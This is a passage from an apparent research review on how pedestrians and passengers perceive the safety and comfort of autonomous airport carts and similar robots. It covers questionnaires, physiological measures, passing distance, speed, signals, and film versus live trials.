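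To check the questionnaire's structure, researchers had another 159 people answer the 12 questions about four new videos. The model that fit their answers best combined one general sense of danger with the four components. The general sense of danger accounted for about 86% of the variation in total scores, so averaging all 12 answers is reasonable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers are with one another, was 0.95.

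Molan and colleagues compared the questionnaire with Godspeed by having 104 people watch three videos, fill in both questionnaires for each, and rank the robots from least to most dangerous. Another 124 people did the same but ranked the robots by safety. The researchers then tested how well each questionnaire predicted the rankings, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for complexity. A lower AIC is better, and they treated a difference of two or more as significant.

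| People ranked the robots by | AIC, Perceived Danger | AIC, Godspeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | 511.1 | 607.4 |
| Safety | 600.4 | 732.3 |

The new scale did much better than Godspeed, even for the safety rankings, where its wording gave it less of an advantage. But the comparison may not have been entirely fair, because people answered the new scale as if they were in the video, whereas the Godspeed instruction is to rate one's own emotional state. Someone watching a robot arm throw a stranger out of a chair can truthfully answer "relaxed". Molan and colleagues don't report changing that instruction.

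The new scale also benefits from having twelve questions rather than three, because random errors in the answers tend to cancel out. Its alphas in these two groups were 0.98 and 0.97. A three-question version with equally strong correlations between questions would have alphas of about 0.92 and 0.89, still higher than Godspeed's 0.82 and 0.71, so length explains only part of the difference in consistency.

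In an in-person test, 21 people stood 4 metres from Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot took a screwdriver from a board, walked towards them and dropped it about a metre in front of them. Everyone saw this once with the robot walking at 0.5 metres per second and once at 2 metres per second. Average perceived danger was 2.09 in the slow version and 2.37 in the fast one. The 0.28 difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.5, so the true effect could be very small.

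Participants in that experiment didn't fill in the Godspeed scale, so we can't tell from it which questionnaire is more sensitive to a real robot. None of the four experiments involved a cart, and Molan and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles only as a subject for future study. Even at its faster speed, Spot moved at less than half the top speed of the cart in the Waterloo survey, and it carried no rider.

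The Perceived Danger scale is probably better than Godspeed for measuring whether people think a cart might hurt them, since Godspeed has no question about that. It isn't obviously better for measuring comfort, because a cleaner who hates close passes but knows the cart won't hit her might score low on nearly all of its 12 questions.

### Watching people and measuring their bodies

People fill in questionnaires after an encounter, when they may have forgotten how they felt halfway through. Some robotics researchers therefore give participants a handheld device for reporting their comfort as the robot moves. With a cart, this could show whether people become uncomfortable when they hear it behind them or only when it draws level. But using the device takes attention away from the cart, which may pass in only a few seconds.

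Researchers can also watch what people do. Rubagotti and colleagues report that a typical measure is the distance people keep from the robot, on the assumption that they come closer when they feel safer. Measuring distance requires no questions, and it can work with people in a real terminal who don't know they are in a study. But someone may stay close to a cart because a wall or suitcase blocks their way, or step aside to be polite, as some respondents in the Waterloo survey said they would.

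Physiological responses are useful measures because people can't easily control them. Heart rate rises with stress. Stress also makes people sweat, which increases the skin's electrical conductance, and conductance responds faster than heart rate. Researchers also track breathing, activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together, and where people look. People who feel safe usually check a possible source of danger less often.

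These signals are better at showing how strong an emotion is than whether it is pleasant. A passenger who finds the ride thrilling may sweat as much as one who finds it frightening. Rubagotti and colleagues describe early experiments with an industrial robot arm in which Kulić and Croft could estimate how aroused people were but not whether they felt good or bad. Kulić and Croft later did better with models fitted to each individual.

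Physiological measures are also hard to use on people who are walking. Movement affects heart rate, and muscle contractions affect skin conductance. Among the studies Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed, none on mobile robots or drones used physiological measures, and only one on autonomous vehicles did.

Akalin and colleagues studied the easier case of seated people. They recorded heartbeats and skin conductance with a wristband, filmed participants' faces, and trained software to tell whether each safety rating was above or below that participant's own average. The software was right 79% of the time with the wristband data and 57% with the faces, although the camera filmed from a corner rather than the front.

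The 79% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had to discard the wristband data of 11 of the 27 participants because of poor signals. They tested the software on a quarter of the observations and don't report keeping any participants entirely out of the training data, so it may not work as well on a new person. They also treated the questionnaire answers as correct, so the wristband could at best reproduce them.

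Heart rate alone would have been a misleading measure of perceived safety. Average heart rate was highest in the normal first round, when participants reported feeling safest, and fell as the session went on. Akalin and colleagues suggest that the decline came from the novelty wearing off.

Pandey and colleagues tried to estimate perceived safety from distance and speed. Their index runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

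index = [(d − s − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between person and robot in metres, and s is the distance the robot would need to stop. The constants come from research on personal space, which puts intimate distance below 0.46 metres and public distance above 3.7 metres. The exponent ρ varies by person, and the researchers chose the value that best matched each person's ratings. A stationary robot 2.08 metres away scores 0.5 when ρ is 1. It scores 0.82 when ρ is 0.29, the average among the robot's passengers, meaning that someone with this lower ρ tolerates closeness better than someone with a ρ of 1.

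The index can fall even when people report feeling safer. Everyone experienced each way of driving the robot twice. From the first time to the second, the carried participants' own safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, but their average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues concluded that repetition had made these people feel less safe, although the ratings suggest the opposite. If each person's ρ was the same both times, only changes in distance or speed could have lowered the index. A cart operator who relied on such an index could think that passengers were getting more nervous when they were getting used to the cart.

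### Feeling safe without being safe, and the reverse

People can feel in danger when they aren't. Molan and colleagues told participants that the robot Spot avoided obstacles, had an emergency stop button, and couldn't travel far enough to reach them. Participants still rated the robot as more dangerous when it walked faster. A cart with excellent brakes could also frighten people by approaching fast and stopping late.

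Overestimating safety is more dangerous than underestimating it. Molan and colleagues give the example of skid training for new drivers, which has led to more crashes, possibly because drivers who feel safer take more risks. Pedestrians who have repeatedly seen a cart stop might likewise begin to step out in front of it.

A pedestrian could give a cart the highest perceived-safety rating, 5, just before it hits them. At its top speed of 9.5 mph (about 4.25 metres per second), a cart that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 4.5 metres to stop. If someone confidently steps out 3 metres ahead of it, the cart will still be moving at about 2.5 metres per second (5.5 mph) when it reaches them.

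A company that judged its carts only by how safe people feel could make them less safe. A quieter motor might improve perceived-safety ratings because fewer people notice the cart. A warning chime might lower them because it makes people alert, even if it prevents accidents. When a change to the cart raises the ratings, researchers need to check whether the actual risk has gone up.

### What to measure in a cart study

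No single measure covers fear, comfort, expected harm and actual risk. In an experiment with a real cart, this combination of measures would cover all four without exhausting the participants.

| Measure | When | Reason to include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three Godspeed pairs, with surprise reported separately | After each encounter | Allows comparison with the Waterloo survey and shows whether surprise differs from fear |
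| The three physical vulnerability questions from the Perceived Danger scale, reworded for a cart | After each encounter | Godspeed has no question about getting hurt |
| One question about comfort and one about control | After each encounter | Picks up people who dislike the encounter but don't expect harm, and people who feel trapped |
| "When did you first notice the cart?" (pedestrians only) | After each encounter | Separates people who felt calm from people who were unaware |
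| The questions on ominousness and alertness | Once, at the end | Ominousness is mostly about the cart itself, and alertness may be desirable |
| Video of sidesteps, stops and glances | Throughout | Shows reactions that people forget or don't report |
| The cart's record of distance, speed and braking | Throughout | Shows the actual risk |

A pedestrian would answer nine questions per encounter, or 54 for six encounters, as many as the safety ratings alone in the Waterloo survey. Using all 12 Perceived Danger questions every time would double the questions per encounter, and most of the added questions would repeat ones about nervousness or be about a cart that hasn't changed.

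The comfort question needs clear endpoints, such as "very uncomfortable" and "very comfortable". Pandey and colleagues used a seven-point safety question that ran from "unsafe" to "overly safe". People watching the robot gave an average rating of 5.46, and its passengers gave 4.23. The higher rating could mean that the watchers felt safer or that they found the robot needlessly cautious.

Wristbands make sense only for passengers, who sit still, and only as a supplement to other measures. If more than a third of the wristbands produce unusable data, as in Akalin and colleagues' experiment, a study that needs usable data from 60 passengers would have to recruit about 100. The money would be better spent on more participants for the questionnaires and video.

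Since nobody has tested the Perceived Danger questions on carts, researchers should first check that people answer the reworded questions consistently. An online sample watching videos of carts would be enough for this check. Molan and colleagues aimed for at least 150 people when they checked the structure of their scale.

The researchers should not combine all these measures into one safety score. If pedestrians rate a manoeuvre as relaxed and comfortable but the cart's record shows that it could not have stopped in time, the combined score might be average, even though the company should drop that manoeuvre however much people like it.

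## How do distance, speed and signals affect people near the cart?

The drawings in the Waterloo survey showed which way a cart would go, but a still picture can't convey how fast a cart is moving or how it feels to have one half a metre away, and a flashing light has to be described in a caption. Researchers have therefore studied distance, speed and signals with moving machines, either in a real room or in virtual reality. These were mostly small robots, electric wheelchairs and e-scooters, so applying the results to carts takes some care.

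### Passing distance

*Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology, 2021) reports an experiment in which robots drove past people who were standing still. Twenty people were passed by Pepper, the humanoid robot that Akalin and colleagues used for their quiz, and another 21 by a plain industrial vehicle, 65 cm wide and 90 cm high. Both robots moved at 0.35 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace. They passed in front of the participants, behind them, or on their left or right, at three distances. After each of the 24 passes, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

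Comfort rose steeply with distance at first and then began to level off. The researchers describe this with an inverted Gaussian, which is a bell curve turned upside down:

C = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort, and d is the distance in centimetres between the centres of the person and the robot when they are closest. a sets how far comfort can rise above its minimum of 1, and σ sets how gradually it rises with distance. When the industrial vehicle passed on the right, the best fit was a = 5.39 and σ = 46.14.

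- At 60 cm, d²/2σ² is 3,600/4,258 = 0.85, and exp(−0.85) is 0.43. Comfort is 1 + 5.39 × 0.57 = 4.1.
- At 100 cm, d²/2σ² is 10,000/4,258 = 2.35, and exp(−2.35) is 0.095. Comfort is 1 + 5.39 × 0.905 = 5.9.

The same calculation for the other sides gives these values:

| The industrial vehicle passes | Comfort at 60 cm | Comfort at 100 cm | Highest comfort the curve can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
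| In front | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| On the right | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| On the left | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Behind | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Extra distance helped less when the vehicle passed behind people. The fitted values for each side are not very precise, but average comfort was also lower for passes behind. With the industrial vehicle, comfort averaged 5.36 for passes in front and 4.87 for passes behind. The gap was wider with Pepper, at 5.47 in front and 4.19 behind. Some participants said they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate but couldn't see where it was going.

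The side, left or right, made no significant difference with either robot. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) found the same with walking people in the first of two experiments for *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*. Thirty-two people walked along a taped line in a corridor 2.2 metres wide while Pepper came towards them and passed at distances from 50 to 130 cm. Comfort again rose with distance, from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm. Beyond 90 cm, another 10 cm made no significant difference to comfort.

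The order of the passes also affected the ratings. Comfort ratings averaged 6.19 when the robot passed a little further away each time and 5.64 when it passed a little closer each time, although the distances were the same. Neggers and colleagues think people were comparing each pass with the one before. The same distance can therefore get different ratings, and a traveller who has just had a cart pass two metres away may be less comfortable with the next pass than one who has just squeezed past a luggage trolley.

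### Speed, and being overtaken

In their second 2022 experiment, Neggers and colleagues used an industrial vehicle and varied its speed from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. The vehicle either came towards the participants or started behind them and tried to overtake. Twenty-two people took part, and the researchers analysed ratings from 21 of them.

People were less comfortable at higher speeds and when the vehicle overtook them from behind. Comfort averaged 5.51 for passing and 4.55 for overtaking. Some of that gap is due to speed, because the vehicle overtook only at the two highest speeds. But overtaking also scored lower than passing at the same speed and distance.

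The slowest speed was an exception at distances of 80 cm or more, where people were less comfortable with a vehicle moving at 0.35 metres per second than with one moving at 0.8. The researchers suggest that participants disliked having to wait for it to finish, or wondered why a vehicle they had seen go faster was now moving so slowly. If the second explanation is right, a cart that moves very slowly through a terminal for safety could make people uneasy because it seems to hesitate.

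Participants in the overtaking test walked only 4.5 metres at about 1 metre per second, so the vehicle often failed to get past them when it travelled at 1.25 metres per second. Many of the "overtaking" ratings therefore describe having a machine just behind one's shoulder, which makes them more useful for understanding how people feel when a cart waits behind a slow walker. The low scores fit with the responses of Waterloo participants who wanted to step aside because a cart behind them made them anxious.

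Unlike the earlier experiments, this one found an effect of side. People were more comfortable when the vehicle overtook on their left (4.89) than on their right (4.21), as Dutch traffic rules would suggest. But when it came towards them, they slightly preferred it on their right (5.62 against 5.39), which goes against those rules. A fault in the vehicle explains both results better than the rules do. It drifted to its own left by about 15 cm on each run, so it moved towards people when it overtook on their right or met them on their left, the two cases they rated lower.

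Tape on the floor marked where participants should walk, so, unlike people in a terminal, they never had to guess which way the robot would go. These findings therefore don't mean that a cart can choose its side freely.

### How far do the numbers stretch?

Neggers and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the person to the centre of the vehicle, which is misleading for wider vehicles. Their participants' shoulders were about 41 cm wide, so a vehicle 65 cm wide leaves a gap of 47 cm at a distance of 100 cm, but only 7 cm at 60 cm. A cart 1.2 metres wide would hit the person at 60 cm, and its centre would have to be about 128 cm away to leave a 47 cm gap.

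Neggers and colleagues list the vehicle in their second 2022 experiment as 48 cm wide. This looks like a copying mistake, because the listed length, width and height are exactly those they had earlier given for Pepper. If they used the 65 cm wide vehicle again, the gaps were more than 8 cm smaller than the listed width implies.

The comfort formula for the industrial vehicle may not hold for a woman walking down the middle of a 5-metre corridor as a cart overtakes her with about 55 cm to spare. Based on the gap alone, it would put her comfort at about 6.0 out of 7. But the formula describes a machine moving at 0.35 metres per second past somebody who is standing still and knows it is coming. The woman can't see the cart, and its top speed is twelve times as high. Even the fastest robot in Eindhoven reached only 40% of the cart's top speed, and it carried no passengers, whose weight would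 make a collision worse.

As with the robots studied, comfort near a cart probably rises with distance and then levels off, and is probably lower when the cart moves faster or approaches from behind. Neggers and colleagues expect the curve to have a similar shape for other robots, but say that researchers must measure a and σ again for each one. Because there are only two values to estimate, an experiment with a real cart would need perhaps four or five distances at each speed.

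### Vehicles as fast as a cart

E-scooters are narrow and have a human rider, but they travel at a cart's speed or faster. In one experiment, e-scooters approached 25 people from the front at three speeds and at different distances to the side. The faster the scooter, the farther away it was when people began to move away from it, but the gap they left as it passed was about the same at every speed.

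A virtual-reality experiment with 75 people, *Experimental Investigation of Pedestrians Interacting with E-Scooter Riders on Residential Roads*, gave a partly similar result. Participants kept more space in front of them when an e-scooter approached at 30 km/h than at 10 km/h. They also kept more space to the side at the higher speed, but only when the scooter rode on one side of the pavement. They had the least space beside them when it rode down the centre. This agrees with the Waterloo respondents' dislike of a cart in the middle of a crowd, although participants may have had no room to move further away.

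If people respond to speed mainly by reacting earlier, a fast cart disturbs people farther down the corridor but doesn't necessarily need more room on either side. Leaving someone plenty of room while passing won't undo the effect of approaching them quickly.

Time to collision combines distance and speed into one number, the gap between two parties divided by the speed at which it is closing. Jafari and Liu (2024), in *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users' Discomfort Metric*, propose a version based on how people perceive that time. They tested it with an e-scooter and a pedestrian in a hallway and found that this measure correlated strongly with what participants reported.

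Perceived time can differ from actual time because someone who can't see a cart can't tell how long it will take to reach her. If a cart at full speed is 10 metres in front of someone walking towards it at 1.1 metres per second, they will meet in 1.9 seconds. If it is 10 metres behind her, it needs 3.2 seconds, because she is walking away from it. People in both Eindhoven and the Waterloo survey minded a cart behind them more than one in front, even though the cart behind takes longer to arrive.

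Pedestrians don't always feel safer around slower e-scooters either. *Environmentally friendly, but behaviorally complex?*, a review of e-scooter research, describes a virtual-reality experiment in Singapore by Che, Lum and Wong (2020), in which 30 pedestrians rated scooters moving at 10, 15 and 20 km/h. They felt safer at 10 or 15 km/h than at 20 when a scooter overtook them, and safest at 15 when it came towards them. This is mildly encouraging for the designers of the cart in the Waterloo survey, which has a top speed of about 15 km/h. But the result may not apply to the cart, because a scooter is much narrower and people in virtual reality know that nothing can hit them.

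### Riding through a crowd

Passengers experience distance differently from pedestrians, since other people come towards them and they can't steer. For *Passenger's Comfort Recognition during Autonomous Navigation of Personal Mobility Vehicles*, Isono, Yoshitake and Shino of the University of Tokyo seated ten men in their twenties on a real but stationary mobility scooter. A headset showed them riding along a 6-metre-wide mall aisle with 30 pedestrians coming the other way. They pulled a lever to show how uncomfortable they were at each moment.

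The researchers treated the passenger's personal space as an oval that reached 5.6 metres ahead and 0.8 metres to each side, adapting the dimensions from earlier work. They found 46 stretches of the ride when at least two passengers were uncomfortable at once, and a pedestrian was inside the oval in 41 of them.

How deeply pedestrians entered the oval explained about 60% of the variation in discomfort. That figure may be too high, because the researchers added up both measures over time, so a long stretch scores high on both. *Autonomous Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles Considering Passenger Tolerance to Approaching Pedestrians* (2024) avoids this problem by reanalyzing the same rides using the highest values instead. It reports a correlation of 0.81, so the relationship seems to be real.

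Passengers also cared about how the scooter responded to pedestrians. In stretches that were more uncomfortable than the pedestrians' closeness would predict, the scooter typically had room to avoid somebody but neither slowed down nor turned. Passengers minded less when there was no room. Isono and colleagues identified six of the seven worst cases, with one false alarm, by looking for moments when the scooter had gone more than 3.35 seconds without taking avoiding action and had been able to take it for more than 0.7 seconds. They chose these thresholds to fit the same 25 stretches, so the thresholds may work less well on new rides.

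*Autonomous Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles Considering Passenger Tolerance to Approaching Pedestrians* also reports a new experiment with 11 men and women, in which the vehicle drove straight ahead at 1.1 metres per second and left all the avoiding to the pedestrian. Passengers tolerated a close pass better when the pedestrian was heading for a wider gap and when the pedestrian's path was straighter. In the earlier rides, where the vehicle did avoid people, passengers were more tolerant when the vehicle and pedestrian moved more sharply relative to each other. The researchers think passengers in both cases wanted to see in advance that there would be no collision.

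The groups were very small and made up of young people, whereas mobility scooters mostly carry older people. Still, the results suggest that passengers will accept close passes in a crowd as long as the cart visibly does what it can. This matches the views of the Waterloo passengers who said a cart shouldn't rely on people to move out of its way.

Harada, Yoshitake and Shino (2024), in *Pedestrian's Avoidance Behavior Characteristics Against Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicles for Smooth Avoidance*, found that a vehicle's rate of turn affected how far pedestrians moved aside and how well they tolerated the manoeuvre. They conclude that controlling the rate of turn could let a vehicle pass people in less space. In the Waterloo survey, respondents strongly disliked a cart that steered around someone at full speed, but the drawing couldn't show how sharply it turned. Respondents may have pictured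 a violent swerve, and might have rated a gentle curve that began ten metres earlier more highly.

### Does a signal help?

The lights and projected path made Waterloo respondents feel safer, but the respondents were given an explanation of these signals. People walking near a moving cart have to notice a signal and work out what it means while they decide where to walk.

The timing of a signal could affect how people respond. In *Causal Discovery from Psychological States to Walking Behaviors for Pedestrians*, Liu, Li and colleagues asked 18 people to cross the path of a self-driving wheelchair, which approached at up to 1.6 metres per second and always stopped for them. Sometimes it gave no signal. At other times, a screen and a voice announced that it would stop, either about a second before it braked or just as it began to brake, or announced that it had stopped. The researchers timed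 participants' walking, and after each of 12 crossings participants rated six statements about feelings such as understanding, danger and trust.

The four conditions differed significantly in how well people understood and predicted the wheelchair, how dangerous it felt and how much they trusted it, but not in how much they hesitated. The researchers don't report which timings were better. The crossings without a signal always came first, so some of the improvement could come from people getting used to the wheelchair.

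Across all the crossings, people who found the wheelchair's intentions easier to understand trusted it more (a correlation of 0.78) and felt less danger (−0.73). Liu and colleagues conclude that understanding produces these feelings, but their statistical analysis did not allow any of its other variables to influence understanding. The effect could plausibly also run the other way, since someone who already trusts a machine may be quicker to say they understand it.

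A vehicle can also show its path continuously. For *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), Yue, Yu and colleagues designed a projection that draws the vehicle's next three seconds of travel on the ground in cyan. They tested it in virtual reality with 18 people aged 18 to 34, almost all of them women. Participants walked through a campus shared space where small vehicles drove at up to 10 km/h. They did this once with several vehicles that projected no path, once with several that did, and once with a single vehicle that did. Questionnaires measured perceived safety, trust, mental workload and how pleasant and practical the experience was.

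With several vehicles around, the projection significantly improved all of these ratings. Without it, at least half of the participants said guessing the vehicles' intentions was exhausting. The experiment didn't test a single vehicle without the projection, so it can't show how much the projection helps when there is only one. Participants found it hard to tell from the projection whether a vehicle was slowing down or stopping, and six suggested adding a sound for stopping.

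Eight of the 18 participants felt that the projected paths invaded their space and challenged their right of way. Six others thought nobody has absolute priority in a shared space, and some people enjoyed letting a vehicle go first as an act of courtesy. Yue and colleagues intended the projection to let pedestrians give way if they wanted to, so that the vehicle wouldn't always have to. The eight who objected understood the projection well enough but disagreed with what it implied about who should go first.

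This problem could be worse on a cart. In three seconds, a cart moving at 10 km/h covers a strip about 8 metres long. At the cart's full speed of 9.5 mph, the strip is nearly 13 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, or about 15 square metres. In a crowd as dense as the one in the Tokyo experiments, about two people would be standing in that strip at any moment.

### A signal with the opposite meaning

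Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026), in *From Passersby to Placemaking*, tested signals designed to suit one particular place, a pedestrian street at the University of Sydney. Their 25 participants stood in a virtual version of the street, made from 360-degree video, while a passenger pod approached at 2 metres per second and stopped about 2 metres away. In every version, a band of light pulsed on the front of the pod to show that it would stop and give way. Three versions added something to the band:

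- **Glow:** the whole body of the pod pulsed blue.
- **Wave:** the pod projected glowing sea waves onto the ground around it.
- **Step:** the paving tiles lit up as the pod rolled over them.

Participants spoke their thoughts aloud and then filled in questionnaires. The researchers measured perceived safety with a version of the Godspeed scale that dropped the troublesome quiescent/surprised pair, kept the other two pairs, and added unsafe/safe and timid/confident. The four items had high internal consistency (alpha = 0.94).

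Glow scored significantly lower on perceived safety than either the plain light band or the lit tiles. Eight participants felt that the glow meant they should move, the opposite of its intended meaning. One interpreted it as a polite "Excuse me, please move", while others thought of emergency vehicles. They misread the signal even though the researchers had explained it to them by email three days earlier, again the day before, and once more when they arrived.

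Nearly half of the participants liked the lit tiles best, but the tiles didn't score significantly higher on perceived safety than the plain light band. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that a cart needs a more decorative signal than the band. Wang and colleagues still suggest that attractive signals are likely to make people feel safer, because people who found a design more attractive also felt safer with it. That correlation could equally mean that people like a signal more when they already feel safe.

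### The passengers hear it too

Passengers on an open vehicle witness all its exchanges with pedestrians. In *Is Silent External Human–Machine Interface (eHMI) Enough?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had 24 people aged 22 to 29 each ride a self-driving wheelchair around a university building at up to 1 metre per second. On each of three laps, the wheelchair met an actor at four blind corners. Both stopped, and the wheelchair signalled that the actor could go first. The actor declined, and the wheelchair signalled thanks and drove on.

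On one lap, the wheelchair communicated only through text and cartoon eyes on a screen facing the pedestrian. On the other two, it also spoke, in either a neutral voice or a warm, effusive one. Passengers rated each encounter from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Text only | Neutral voice | Effusive voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exchange was easy to understand | 2.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
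| I felt awkward | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| The vehicle communicated too much | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| I worried about attracting attention | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

With text alone, passengers sat in silence while a stranger appeared to talk to nobody, and some felt left out. The neutral voice fixed this. The effusive voice was just as easy to understand, but it embarrassed people, and its awkwardness score did not differ significantly from that of text alone.

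The experiment doesn't prove that a cart has to talk. Passengers couldn't see the screen, and a second screen facing them might have worked just as well, with less noise for others in the terminal. The researchers also used actors as pedestrians and didn't measure their reactions, so the evidence for the neutral voice comes only from passengers. The wheelchair always offered to give way, and passengers might feel much more awkward on a cart that told people to move. Passengers in the Waterloo survey rated asking for a way through as less comfortable than following.

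### Information or an order?

A signal informs people if they can use it to decide what to do. It becomes an order if the only sensible response is to get out of the way. The difference often depends less on the signal than on what the cart will do if nobody moves. Here are some possibilities for the woman in the corridor with a cart behind her:

| Signal | What the cart does if she keeps walking | Effect on her |
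| --- | --- | --- |
| A projected path that ends a metre behind her | Follows at her pace | Tells her it is waiting |
| A projected path that curves past her on the left | Overtakes with room to spare | Tells her not to step left |
| A chime after the cart has slowed to her pace | Keeps following | Makes a request she can refuse |
| A projected path that runs under her feet | Keeps coming and brakes late | Orders her to move |
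| A chime at full speed | Keeps coming and brakes late | Orders her to move |

A signal can make people feel that they have to move even when the cart is stopping, as eight people did with the glowing pod. Its bright pulsing light probably reminded them of ambulances and police cars. Others may have had the same impression without mentioning it, since these eight volunteered theirs while thinking aloud or in interviews. Researchers who test signals should ask everyone a direct question after each encounter, such as "What did you think you were supposed to do?" This won't show up in ratings of safety and trust, because someone who feels obliged to step aside may still feel quite safe.

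Orders are sometimes necessary, because a cart that can't stop in time has to tell people to move, however rude that is.

How often a cart's warning amounts to an order to move depends on the cart's speed. A cart that needs 4.5 metres to stop from full speed can't stop in time for anyone closer than that, so they have to move when it warns them. With the same brakes, it needs only about 30 cm at a walking pace of 1.1 metres per second. A slow cart can signal what it is about to do and let people respond as they like, while a fast one in a crowd would be ordering people to move most of the time.

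## Do answers to drawings predict reactions to real vehicles?

One respondent in the Waterloo survey looked at a sketch on a screen and said she would step to the right for a cart. An airport that plans to run real carts needs to know whether people like her would do the same in a terminal and how they would feel about it. Researchers can study encounters with carts in five main ways, listed from least to most realistic.

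| Method | What it adds | What it still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketch | Shows who is where and what the cart could do, at very little cost | Movement, sound and a sense of size |
| Video | Real movement and speed | The machine can't react to the viewer or hit them |
| Virtual reality | A life-size scene that people can look around in and sometimes walk through | Any risk of injury |
| Live trial | A real machine, and a person who has to get out of its way | Surprise, because participants know they are in a study and that someone is keeping them safe |
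| Field observation | People with luggage, phones and somewhere to be | Control over who meets the vehicle and how, and usually any record of what they felt |

The order is only rough. A film can reproduce a robot's speed exactly, but the viewer can't affect what the robot does next. *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which babies happily interacted with their mothers over live video but became distressed when they saw a recording, because the mother's reactions no longer matched their own. A walker and a cart in a corridor also keep reacting to each other, which neither a film nor a drawing can reproduce.

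### The same robot, live and on film

Woods and colleagues tested whether people respond to a filmed robot as they do to a live one. At the University of Hertfordshire, 15 people sat in an armchair while a robot brought them a TV remote control from the front, the left or the right. They also watched films of the same approaches with an actor in the chair. Half watched the films before the live approaches, and the rest watched them afterward.

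The percentages of matching answers look high partly because some answers would match by chance. If nearly everyone dislikes the approach from the front, a person's two answers will usually agree even if they are unrelated. The last column shows the agreement expected from chance alone, calculated from how often people gave each answer.

| Question | Same answer live and on film | Expected by chance |
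| --- | --- | --- |
| Which approach do you like most? | 57% | 44% |
| Which approach do you like least? | 85% | 74% |
| Is the speed too slow, about right or too fast? | 87% | 47% |

Only the answers about speed agreed much more often than expected by chance, and the robot never went faster than 0.4 metres per second. Agreement on stopping distance ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the direction.

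The films predicted the group's preferences much better than they predicted each person's. In both the live trial and the films, seven people preferred the approach from the right, six preferred the left and one preferred the front. Six people gave a different answer on film than in the live trial, but the changes cancelled out. A company that has to choose one behaviour for everybody cares more about these totals than about any one person's answer.

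People liked the robot's approach from the front least, both live and on film. The researchers had expected them to prefer it, since they could see the robot all the time. The films alone would also have been enough to correct that assumption.

A larger trial with 42 people, in a rented flat near the university, gave similar results. When participants stood with their backs to a wall, they rated the approach from straight ahead least comfortable, at 3.33 out of 5 live and 3.62 on film. They rated the front-left approach 4.05 live and 4.14 on film, and the front-right approach 4.19 and 4.29.

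The two methods gave different results for efficiency when participants sat at a table. On film, people rated approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind, but in live trials they showed no significant preference. Perhaps people watching a series of clips notice differences that hardly matter to them in person. The same could happen with sketches, where respondents have little to do except compare the options.

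These trials were small, so finding no significant difference between film and live ratings doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. The robot was also slow and was bringing people something they had asked for, so a cart coming up behind a stranger is a much harder test of whether film ratings match live ones.

### When do people step aside?

Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, made the comparison at speeds closer to a cart's. They filmed a delivery robot driving down a university corridor at seven speeds from 1 to 7 mph, towards a camera moving at a slow walking pace. Seventy-four people watched the films and pressed a button when they thought it was time to change their path. Before watching, 26 of them had stood next to an open door in the same corridor while the real robot drove towards them, and had stepped through the door when they felt the robot was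 too close.

People moved aside much later for the real robot. The distances below are the averages that Song and colleagues report. The times, calculated from those distances, are how long the robot and the person would have taken to meet if neither had changed course.

| Robot's speed | Distance on film | Distance live | Time left on film | Time left live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mph | 5.05 m | 1.48 m | 3.9 s | 3.3 s |
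| 4 mph | 7.36 m | 3.15 m | 2.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 7 mph | 9.12 m | 4.56 m | 2.3 s | 1.5 s |

At 1 mph, film viewers reacted when the robot was more than three times as far away as it was when live participants reacted, but much of this difference comes from the moving camera. The camera travelled at 0.84 metres per second, nearly twice as fast as the robot, while the live participants stood still. Measured in time, the film viewers reacted only about half a second earlier. At 7 mph they still reacted about 0.8 seconds earlier, so the camera's movement doesn't explain the whole difference.

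The instructions also differed. Film viewers were told to choose the right moment to avoid a collision, while live participants were told to wait until they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, which probably happens later. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to film itself.

The ranking of the speeds was the same in both versions. People were most comfortable at 2 mph, followed by 1 mph, and their comfort fell with each increase above 2 mph. Their sense of safety fell with each increase from 1 to 7 mph.

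But the ratings themselves differed at higher speeds. At 1 mph, average comfort was 5.48 out of 7 both on film and live. At 5 mph, it was 4.46 on film and 3.31 live. At 7 mph, the sense of safety was 3.37 on film and 2.60 live. Song and colleagues don't report testing these differences for significance. The differences could mean that film makes a fast robot less frightening, or that the live participants felt worse because they had let it come closer.

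Song and colleagues also fitted a line to each set of distances, where v is the robot's speed in miles per hour and d is the distance in metres at which people step aside:

- on film: d = 4.34 + 0.65v
- live: d = 0.93 + 0.53v

The slopes are similar, so the films showed roughly how much extra distance each additional mile per hour requires, but the intercepts are far apart. At the Waterloo cart's top speed of 9.5 mph, the film formula gives 10.5 metres and the live one gives 6.0 metres, which the cart would cover in only 1.4 seconds. Both figures extrapolate beyond the speeds tested, and a cart is larger than a delivery robot. Still, the difference shows how a company that relied on film alone could misjudge when to sound a chime.

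People don't always prefer the speed that feels safest. When the people who watched the films compared all seven speeds side by side, they chose 5 mph most often, although they had rated every slower speed as safer and more comfortable. Some who chose the faster speeds said the slow robot seemed odd or faulty.

### Virtual and real encounters

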